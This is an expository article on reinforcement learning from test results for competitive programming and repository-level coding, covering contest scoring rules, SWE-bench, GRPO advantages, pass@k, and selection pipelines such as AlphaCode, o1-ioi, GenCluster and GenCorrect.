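# Reinforcement learning for competitive programming and repository-level software engineering

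## Contest problems, repository tasks and reinforcement learning from tests

Reinforcement learning from tests trains a language model to program by running the code it writes against a set of tests, then adjusting the model so that passing code becomes more likely and failing code less likely. Most of the tasks come from programming contests and software repositories, which researchers also use to evaluate models. Contests set short, self-contained algorithmic puzzles, and their organisers write tests to judge the answers. Repositories, which store a project's files and their history, contain bug reports, the changes that fixed those bugs, and the developers' tests.

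### A contest problem

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem named "Backspace" as its example of medium difficulty. The problem comes from Codeforces, a website that runs weekly contests for tens of thousands of participants. It gives two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. Someone types s from left to right but may press Backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must print YES if t can result and NO if it cannot. For example, pressing Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters of "ababa" gives "ba", but no choice of presses gives "bb".

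The statement also limits each input to 100,000 pairs of strings and 200,000 characters in all, and gives the program two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. These limits determine which algorithms are good enough. A program that tried every combination of keystrokes would face over a million possibilities for a string of 20 letters, and no computer could try them all for a string of 100,000. A fast solution reads both strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair of letters. If they differ, it skips two letters of s, because pressing Backspace in place of the last letter also removes the letter before it. The program never has to go back, so its running time grows in proportion to the input.

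Competitors see a few example inputs with the correct outputs. A server then runs the submitted program on hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all, but may not explain a failure. A program that handles the examples still fails if it is too slow on long strings or wrong on an unusual short one.

Contests differ in how much credit they give for partly correct solutions. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams of three share one computer for five hours, gives none. Under the ICPC rules for the 2026 World Finals, judges accept or reject each submission, and a rejected team learns only the type of failure: compilation error, run-time error, time limit exceeded or wrong answer. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, and ties go to the team with the lower total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes elapsed before its accepted submission,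 plus 20 for every earlier rejection on that problem except compilation errors. A team that solves a problem at minute 90 after two wrong answers adds 130 minutes to its total.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an individual contest for school students, is more forgiving. Contestants get three tasks on each of two days, each task worth 100 points, for a maximum of 600. The organisers divide every task into subtasks with their own points, usually by varying the constraints on the input, so a slow but correct algorithm can still collect something. The IOI rules for 2026 define the score in three steps:

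- A submission's score on a subtask is the minimum of its scores on the test cases in that subtask, so one failed case sinks the subtask.
- The contestant's score on a subtask is the maximum over all submissions, of which the rules allow 50 per task.
- The task score is the sum over subtasks.

In an example from the rules, one submission earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and another earns 0 and 40. The best score on each subtask counts, so the contestant gets 30 + 40 = 70, although each program earns only 40 by itself. This rule helps an AI system that can produce thousands of programs, since different programs can earn points on different subtasks.

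### A repository task

A repository task begins with a complaint about existing software. One complaint was that Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, accepted usernames ending in an invisible newline character. Django checked each name against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches both at the end of a text and just before a final newline. The fix, reproduced in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaced `$` with `\Z` on two lines of one file, because `\Z` matches only at the true end.

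Those two lines are easy to write once one knows where they belong, but finding the right place is much of the work. This is the most visible difference between a repository task and a contest problem. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that made repository tasks standard. Its tasks come from GitHub, a code-hosting site where users file "issues" (bug reports or feature requests) and developers answer with "pull requests" (proposed changes to the code). The model receives an issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and must return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the codebase has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The gold patch, the change that the human developers merged, edits an average of about 33 lines across 1.7 files.

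Jimenez and colleagues built a set of tasks that a machine could grade by filtering about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They first selected those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files, a sign that the developer had contributed a test for the fix. For each candidate, they installed the old code with the new tests and ran the tests, then added the rest of the developer's change and ran them again. They kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing and nothing broke during installation.

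The before-and-after runs also divide the tests into two groups for grading. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they catch a patch that fixes the issue but breaks something else. For the Django issue, a fail-to-pass test would submit a name with a trailing newline and check that it is rejected, while a pass-to-pass test might check that ordinary names are still accepted. The model writes its patch without access to any of these tests. The grader then applies the patch, runs both groups, and counts the issue as resolved only if every test passes.

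The median task has 51 tests that check existing behaviour, but only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the other 60%, a single test checks whether the patch resolves the issue. The benchmark was still hard in 2023, when Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three reviewers per task, to remove those with vague issue descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. The remaining 500 tasks form SWE-bench Verified, which became the usual benchmark for coding agents. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, citing remaining faults in the tests and contamination, which means that models' training data included the test problems or their solutions.

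### From a verdict to a reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that chooses the next action given the situation so far. Here the model is the policy, each token is an action, and a rollout is a complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final program or patch.

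The two main ways to improve such a policy are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. SFT trains the model on finished answers by raising the probability of each token in them. Alongside SWE-bench, for example, Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on issues paired with their gold patches. Because SFT needs no grader, they could include pull requests without tests, which gave them 19,000 training pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and instead of finished answers the trainer must supply a verifier, which decides whether an attempt succeeded.

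Tests are a natural verifier because correct programs can look nothing alike. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, compared generated programs with reference solutions using BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Running the code avoids this problem. The resulting execution reward is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise.

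Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, set out the standard formulation. Write π(o | q) for the probability that the policy produces rollout o on task q, and R(q, o) for the reward. Training seeks the model parameters θ that maximise the average reward J, and the direction of steepest improvement is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(q, o) · ∇ log π(o | q) ]

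where E is an average over tasks and rollouts. The term ∇ log π(o | q) is the change in parameters that would make rollout o more likely, and the reward decides how much of that change to apply. The tests themselves need no calculus. Nobody has to know how a small edit to a program would alter its verdict, only what the verdict was.

With rewards of 0 and 1 this formula uses the failures only by ignoring them, and it treats a pass on a trivial problem like a pass on a very hard one. A baseline repairs both faults: the trainer subtracts the reward that one would have expected on this task, and the difference is the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, estimates the baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dispensed with that network.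 Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same task and lets them serve as one another's baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and two programs pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The variance here is computed by dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025); dividing by seven instead gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing programs and lowers the probability of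 those in the six failing ones. The results for other outcomes in a group of eight are as follows.

| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

Rare outcomes carry the most weight, partly because of the division by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the standard deviation shrinks when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, which makes the advantages larger.

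The top and bottom rows matter most in practice. If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does, and every program gets an advantage of exactly zero. The same happens if all eight pass. In both cases, the model learns nothing from the verdicts, and the compute used to write and run the programs is wasted. This is not rare. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, only about 8% of its groups of eight will contain a pass, which is why trainers filter problems by difficulty.

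Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model on contest problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 C++ programs for each of 64 problems, 1,024 in all. The training system compiled and ran each program, then gave it a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. A program that would earn partial credit under IOI scoring therefore counted as a failure. The reward is also very sparse, since a rollout of up to 255,000 tokens receives a single score. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so training penalizes a sound idea early in a failed attempt along with the bug that made it fail.

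Perhaps for these reasons, reinforcement learning improved this model less than imitation did. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning raised this model's score on the 2025 IOI problems from 21.7% to 46.7% of the available points, and reinforcement learning then added 1.8 percentage points. Without SFT, 30 steps of reinforcement learning brought the score to only 24.9%. These results come from one small model with a strong teacher and a short training run, so they do not establish the most that reinforcement learning can achieve.

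### Counting successes: pass@k

Because a model can attempt a problem many times, "it solves the problem" is ambiguous until one says how many tries it had. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing a larger number of samples n, counting the c that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

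where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k samples picked at random from the n are all failures. For the eight rollouts with two passes, pass@1 is 1 − 6/8 = 25%, and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. The tempting shortcut of taking the 25% and computing 1 − 0.75⁴ gives 68%; Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

The gap between one try and several can be large. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports 1,162 attempts by an early version of o3 at each problem in a Codeforces set. On one problem, 57 attempts passed, which gives a pass@1 of 4.9% and a pass@10 of 40%. But a pass@k score is achievable in practice only if someone can tell which of the k programs is correct. In a contest, a competitor can find out by submitting each program to the judge, up to any limit the rules set, but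 a developer with ten candidate patches for an open issue has no hidden tests to run them against.

### Two kinds of pass

The training algorithm treats every reward of 1 alike, but the tests behind those rewards have different origins. Contest organisers write tests to judge programs by people they don't know, and the problem statement is meant to settle what the right output is for every permitted input. Before the World Finals, the ICPC judges solve every problem in at least two families of programming languages. The IOI rules treat tailoring a program to the test data as cheating and give a useful criterion for it, which is whether the program would solve significantly fewer cases if an equivalent set of tests replaced the real ones.

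That check seems hard to run on the Django patch. No document fully specifies the project's correct behaviour, and a developer who already had a fix wrote a few tests to go with it, not to grade other solutions. A different patch might pass those tests and still be wrong, or fail them and be right. Passing a project's own test suite may therefore not mean the same thing as passing a contest judge's tests.

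## Generating many candidate programs and choosing which to submit

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries can still score in a contest if its operators can find the correct program within the submission limit. AlphaCode, which DeepMind published in 2022, was the first system to compete with human contestants in this way. It wrote up to a million programs for each problem and submitted at most ten.

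### AlphaCode

To build AlphaCode, Li and colleagues first trained a language model, whose largest version had 41 billion parameters, on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub. They then fine-tuned it on CodeContests, a collection of 13,328 training problems with about 920 human submissions each. They labeled each submission as correct or incorrect, and when the model later generated programs, the prompt always included the "correct" label. The training method, GOLD, is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a fixed set of existing solutions. It concentrates on solutions to which the model already assigns high probability, since a contestant needs only one working program. AlphaCode did not learn from running its own programs, and tests were used only after training, to sort the candidates.

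For each new problem, the system wrote half its programs in Python and half in C++. To vary them further, it put a random difficulty rating and random topic tags into each prompt. It then ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and threw out those that failed, which removed more than 99%. With the largest model, an average of 0.73% passed, or about 7,300 out of a million.

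Thousands of surviving programs are still too many for ten submissions, and many of them are the same solution written differently. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write new test inputs. The system ran the surviving programs on these inputs and clustered those that gave identical outputs on every one, which it could do without knowing the correct outputs. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones behave alike and so form larger clusters.

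Filtering and clustering can make a correct submission much more likely. Suppose that one program among 1,000 is correct. Ten random submissions have a 1% chance of including it. If filtering leaves 20 candidates, including the correct one, the chance rises to 50%. If those 20 fall into eight clusters and the correct program has a cluster to itself, submitting one program per cluster is certain to include it.

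Filtering also makes a larger pool useful. Ten random picks from a million programs are no better than ten from a thousand. Li and colleagues found that the solve rate stayed flat as the pool grew without filtering, but rose steadily with it. The largest model solved the following shares of the 117 validation problems with ten submissions per problem.

| Programs per problem | Filtering only | Filtering and clustering |
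|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of programs improved results by roughly four percentage points. With clustering, 100,000 programs did as well as a million without it.

Li and colleagues also simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. With a limit of ten submissions per problem, it placed in the top 54.3% on average, slightly below the median contestant, and used an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without that limit, it placed in the top 48.8% but used 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

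### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor that kept this sequence of steps but replaced the models. As before, the system sampled up to a million programs per problem, now using several fine-tuned versions of Gemini Pro, a general-purpose model that was new at the time. About 5% of the programs passed the example tests, leaving about 50,000. The system grouped these into clusters and kept the ten largest. Another Gemini Pro model, fine-tuned to estimate a program's probability of being correct, then picked the highest-scoring program in each cluster.

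AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests within ten submissions, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85% of contestants, compared with 46% for AlphaCode.

AlphaCode 2 introduced the learned scorer and the stronger generator together, so these results do not separate their effects. However, it needed only about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode with a million, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the generator. Pass rates vary between problems, but with only 100 programs, a scorer has few candidates to choose from. If 5% pass the example tests, for instance, the system can submit all five.

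### Ranking clusters at the olympiad

Because the IOI scores by subtask, a system must also decide which subtask to target with each of its 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI entered the 2024 olympiad with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training on code. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the engineers made a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask and sampled 10,000 programs per subtask.

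The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and validators to check whether an input obeyed the subtask's constraints. The system accepted an input if it passed at least 75% of the validators. It collected 256 inputs per subtask and clustered the candidate programs by their outputs on those inputs, as AlphaCode had done.

However, it ranked the clusters by score rather than by size. Each program's score combined a learned estimate of quality with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it, so after a failed attempt the system was more likely to choose a different cluster. OpenAI tuned the scoring weights by simulating earlier olympiads. The system submitted programs for the subtasks in rotation, starting with the hardest.

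The system also used solved subtasks to filter candidates for the harder subtasks that contained them. A program for the full problem must handle the small inputs too, so the system discarded any candidate whose outputs on those inputs differed from those of the subtask's solution.

The pipeline earned 213 points out of 600. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156, and 10,000 submissions per problem, without selection, earned 362.14. The pipeline thus recovered 57 of the 206 points between these two scores. Most of that gap came from good programs that the system had written but not submitted. OpenAI's next model, o3, later scored 395.64 on the same problems with a far simpler rule, submitting the 50 programs out of 1,024 that had taken the most computation to write. As with AlphaCode 2, improving the generator raised the score more than careful selection did.

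In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tried to improve selection. Their system, GenCluster, generated 5,000 programs per subtask with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. It grouped the programs by their outputs on 100 generated inputs, then ranked the clusters by a tournament. The program with the longest reasoning represented its cluster in ten matches against random opponents. In each match, the language model read both programs and chose the better one. GenCluster randomised the order of the two programs because such judges can favour whichever comes last.

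They compared several selection rules on the 2025 olympiad, always with 50 submissions per problem.

| How the system chose | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Random programs | 300.10 |
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with the whole pool | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament, longest-reasoning representatives | 446.75 |

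The last score passed the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. It comes from a single run on six problems, so small differences in the table mean little, but a lead of almost 150 points over random choice is hard to attribute to chance.

The poor result for the largest clusters is more surprising, since AlphaCode relied on that rule. Samadi and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of the problems. When a model rarely finds a correct solution, correct programs form small clusters, and the largest cluster may contain the most common mistake. The length of the reasoning was also an unreliable guide, since long reasoning can reflect either thorough work or confusion. It helped to choose a program within a cluster but did worse than chance when applied to the whole pool, even though o3 had done well with a similar rule.

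In GenCluster, using more test inputs separates good programs from bad ones more cleanly, but it also splits the pool into more clusters, which makes it harder to find the right one before the submissions run out. The best program was in one of the top 50 clusters in 35 of 39 subtasks, but all the subtasks of a problem share its 50 submissions. Judging the programs in the tournament took about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing them.

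### GenCorrect: learning from each round of submissions

GenCluster used verdicts only to decide when to stop working on a subtask. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on an Nvidia model, put earlier submissions and their verdicts in the prompt, and the model wrote 40 programs in each round. The model scored 439.28 on the 2025 olympiad with at most 2,000 generated programs, far fewer than GenCluster's 5,000 per subtask.

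Ficek and colleagues developed this idea into GenCorrect, which they used with the small Nvidia model described earlier and a much larger one with 550 billion parameters. GenCorrect runs for up to five rounds. Each round produces 200 programs and submits ten of them, for a maximum of 50 submissions.

To choose the ten, it looks for programs that are written differently. It calculates the similarity of two programs, sim(p, z), by comparing short overlapping sequences of tokens. The first pick is the program that does best on a few superficial checks, chiefly that it compiles and looks complete. Every later pick follows a farthest-point rule:

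p_next = argmax_{p ∉ S} min_{z ∈ S} [1 − sim(p, z)]

where S is the set of programs picked so far. For each remaining program, the rule finds the most similar pick and measures the distance to it. It then picks the program for which this distance is greatest.

Suppose the first pick is A, and B, C and D have similarities to A of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Their distances from A are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, so the rule picks D next. If C and D have a similarity of 0.8, C's distance to the nearest pick drops from 0.6 to 0.2. C is then a much weaker candidate, because D already covers most of what C would add.

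After ten picks, GenCorrect assigns every program to the pick it most resembles. It then submits the program from each group that does best on the superficial checks. This avoids generating tests and running thousands of programs on them. But two programs can look different and behave identically, in which case one of the submissions is wasted.

The judge returns a score for each subtask, and GenCorrect keeps the best score so far:

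A_r(t) = max( A_{r−1}(t), max_{p ∈ U_r} s_t(p) )

Here A_r(t) is the accumulated score on subtask t after round r, starting from zero, U_r is the set of programs submitted in that round, and s_t(p) is program p's score on subtask t. Take a problem with subtasks worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 points. If the first round solves the first two, the accumulated scores are (10, 20, 0, 0). If a program in the second round fails both of those but solves the third, the scores become (10, 20, 30, 0), for a total of 60. For the third round, the model receives these scores and four earlier programs, with instructions to choose one unfinished subtask and concentrate on it. Only the 40-point subtask is left, and a program that solves it can fail the others without lowering the total, because the IOI also adds up the best score on each subtask.

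Over five rounds, the small model's average score on the 2025 olympiad rose from 360.6 to 468.2, and the large model's from 343.9 to 502.0. The large model passed the gold threshold after three rounds and the small one after four. Part of the gain must come from making 50 submissions instead of ten, and these averages do not show how much comes from the feedback.

According to the same paper, if the models could submit all of their first 200 programs, the small model would score 461 and the large model 505. Submitting only ten lowers those scores by about 100 and 160 points. After five rounds, both models score roughly what they would have scored with unlimited submissions in the first round. The large model gains more from the later rounds because its first pool contains more good programs that the superficial checks miss. Ficek and colleagues think that it also makes better use of the feedback.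 For the live 2026 olympiad, they replaced these checks in the final round with a selection method based on GenCluster's generated inputs.

GenCorrect helped less on the 2025 ICPC World Finals problems. The small model improved from 8.6 to 9.4 solved problems out of 12. The large one improved from 9.0 to 9.6 in two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the ICPC's binary verdicts are less informative than subtask scores. If the judge rejects all ten programs, the model cannot tell which came closest, and two programs that each solve part of a problem do not together count as a solution. The models also had less room to improve, since the large one began with 75% of the ICPC problems but only 57% of the IOI points.

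*Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports a less selective approach to the same contest. The system generated up to 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them lightly and submitted the rest. It solved ten problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. Under ICPC rules, solving a problem on the hundredth attempt could add 1,980 minutes (33 hours) to a team's penalty time in a five-hour contest.

### Where selection fails

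Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, splits the chance of success into two factors:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected | it exists)

No selection rule can help if none of the candidates is correct. For about 8% of AlphaCode's validation problems, the largest model generated a million programs, none of which passed even the example tests. Iyengar reran over 80,000 programs that three Llama and Gemma models had generated for 140 CodeContests problems, and found no correct program for most of the problems.

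The second factor suffers when tests accept wrong programs. Suppose that a fraction p of the candidates is correct, that the tests accept all of these, and that they also accept a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the system submits one accepted program at random, then as the pool grows its chance of success approaches

p / (p + f(1 − p))

When p and f are both 1%, this is about 50%, and more sampling will not raise it. On a harder problem, where p is 0.01%, the limit falls to 1%. Contest rules raise this limit by allowing 10 or 50 attempts.

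*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes how repeated sampling solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so further sampling goes to the hard ones, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. Using a stronger model does not remove the problem. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, using a more thorough set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. The stronger model's wrong programs are probably closer to correct solutions, which makes them harder to catch.

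Model-generated tests can mislead in other ways too. AlphaCode, o1-ioi and GenCluster needed only test inputs for clustering, but if the inputs miss a rare case, a wrong program can share a cluster with correct ones and be submitted instead. Other systems also have the model predict the correct output. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) selects the candidate that passes the most tests of this kind. When a predicted output is wrong, the correct program fails that test, and any program that makes the same mistake passes it. Tests that every candidate passes don't help choose between them.

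Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both faults with *S\**, which takes two candidates, asks a model for inputs that should make them behave differently, runs both programs, and lets the model judge the outputs. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, it raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 47.4% to 70.1%, while picking from the largest cluster gave 55.9%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the selection method, because the system also let the model debug its programs on the example tests before selection.

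This still leaves the final choice to a language model, and asking it more often helps only up to a point. GenCluster's score largely stopped improving after ten matches per cluster. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* by dividing a judge's mistakes into random and systematic ones. Repeating a comparison will usually settle on the right program if the judge prefers the wrong one 30% of the time, but if it prefers the wrong one 80% of the time, repetition makes the wrong choice more likely.

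Buvanesh and colleagues had two models choose among 128 of their own answers to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. As the models did more judging, accuracy levelled off at an average of 14.3 percentage points below pass@128. They estimate that with enough judging, systematic mistakes would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. In a preliminary experiment, using a different model as the judge reduced these mistakes.

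## Training models to reason about contest problems

In the systems described so far, improving the generator usually raised the score more than improving selection did. In the same year as AlphaCode, researchers tried to strengthen generators by rewarding them for writing programs that passed tests. This helped very little until models began to write out long reasoning before the program.

### Early training on unit tests

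Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained a language model with 770 million parameters on APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites, half of them reserved for testing. The training system ran each generated program on the problem's tests and gave it one of four rewards:

- +1.0 if it passed every test
- −0.3 if it ran but failed a test
- −0.6 if it crashed
- −1.0 if it did not compile

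The system then subtracted the reward of a baseline program, which the model wrote by always choosing the most probable token. If the baseline crashed, a program that ran but failed a test earned −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3. A second, smaller network called the critic was trained to predict the test outcome, and its estimates set each token's share of the reward. Without the critic, one misplaced space that broke a Python program would penalize the correct code around it as much as the error itself.

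After SFT alone, the model had a pass@1 of 2.00%. The new training raised this to 2.20%, about ten more problems out of 5,000, and left the score on the hardest, competition-level problems at 0.30%. Better pretraining had helped more, raising pass@1 from 1.30% to 2.00%. When Le and colleagues used the test rewards without also continuing SFT, the score fell to 1.64%. They attribute this to vanishing gradients, meaning the updates became too small to teach the model much.

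The starting model was weak, which probably explains much of this. A model that passes 2% of the time seldom writes a program worth reinforcing, and the graded penalties mostly discourage crude errors. After training, the model's programs compiled more often but also crashed more often. The model also had to write its program, of at most 512 tokens, straight after reading the problem, so it could not work out an algorithm first.

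Other researchers tried different rewards. The survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) describes one system that rewarded code for compiling and another that combined test results with structural similarity scores and a penalty for drifting from the original model. *RLTF* (2023) also trained on unit test feedback.

### Reasoning before the program

Before answering, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes a long chain of thought in which it can break a problem into parts, identify a mistake or abandon an approach that is not working. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning but has published few details. In the usual method, which the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 popularised, the reward depends only on the final answer. For code, it depends on whether the program passes its tests.

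This training doesn't require anyone to write or grade the reasoning. Suppose that in one rollout the model tries a simple rule, finds an input on which the rule fails, switches to another algorithm and writes a program that passes the tests. The update raises the probability of every token in that rollout, including those from the search for the counterexample. Over many problems, reasoning patterns that tend to precede a passing program become more common.

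To measure the effect, OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024, all held after the models' training data ended. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports these ratings:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which does not use long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
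| o1-ioi, with further training on code | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection pipeline | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Further training on code added 134 points to o1's rating, and the selection pipeline added another 407. OpenAI also found that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, although the curves it published for this finding plot performance on competition mathematics, not programming.

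The 2024 IOI scores follow the same order. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. It passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 only when the limit was relaxed to 10,000 submissions per problem, scoring 362.14. With a limit of 50, o3 scored 395.64 without the separate subtask prompts, generated test inputs or clustering that o1-ioi used.

The paper's main finding is that a more thoroughly trained model beat a specialised system without that system's hand-built pipeline. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The version of o3 tested on the IOI problems was later than the one in the table and had more recent training data. It still used a simple rule to choose its 50 submissions.

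OpenAI attributes part of o3's success to ways of checking its work that nobody programmed into it. Both o1 and o3 can run code while they reason. When a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second program that is too slow for the contest but simple enough to trust, and compares the two programs' outputs on small inputs. In the published example, a problem called "Backspace", o3 tested a fast solution on random strings of one to four letters. These were short enough for the slow program to try every combination of keystrokes, which would be infeasible for 100,000 letters.

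If programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them has a bug. The pipeline for o1-ioi also ran programs on generated inputs, but it had no trusted solution to supply the correct outputs. Comparing outputs on small inputs does not catch programs that are too slow or that fail only on large numbers.

### Does the training add ability?

These scores don't show whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Researchers have tried to settle this by comparing pass@k before and after training. If the original model catches up given enough attempts, training may have made success more frequent without increasing the number of problems the model can solve.

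To see how this can happen, suppose that 70% of problems need one approach and 30% need another, and that the model picks between the two at random. It solves any given problem half the time. If training makes it choose the first approach 80% of the time, pass@1 rises to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. But with three attempts, the original model solves 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the problems and the trained one only 84%.

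Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. In one mathematics experiment, 450 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 on the training problems from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. For code, they tested a 7-billion-parameter model that others had trained on 12,000 programming problems. On a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model failed four problems that the original had solved and solved one that the original had not.

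Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers to two mathematics problems. They concluded that a model trained with existing RL methods remains limited by the original model's abilities. In their tests, SFT on a stronger model's reasoning did not have this limitation and raised pass@k at every k they measured.

One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a mathematics answer only if another language model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. The objection is weaker for code, because a program is unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by luck. But Wen and colleagues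 also cite another group's model that kept its lead on LiveCodeBench at large k, which is evidence against a general rule that trained models lose their lead as k grows.

Another reply is that most experiments stopped training too early or gave the model nothing to learn from. *ProRL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long and reported gains on puzzles that the original model could barely solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) set up a cleaner test, using an invented programming language, based on an old computer game, for sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts only tapes containing a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each.

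Ordinary GRPO failed here because every program in a group got a reward of zero. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the model for the fraction of tests it passed. After about 100 steps, this no longer helped. Fewer than 1% of programs passed all the tests by then, but those few successes were enough for the usual reward of 1 or 0 to work. Almost nothing changed for another 450 steps. Then the pass rate rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

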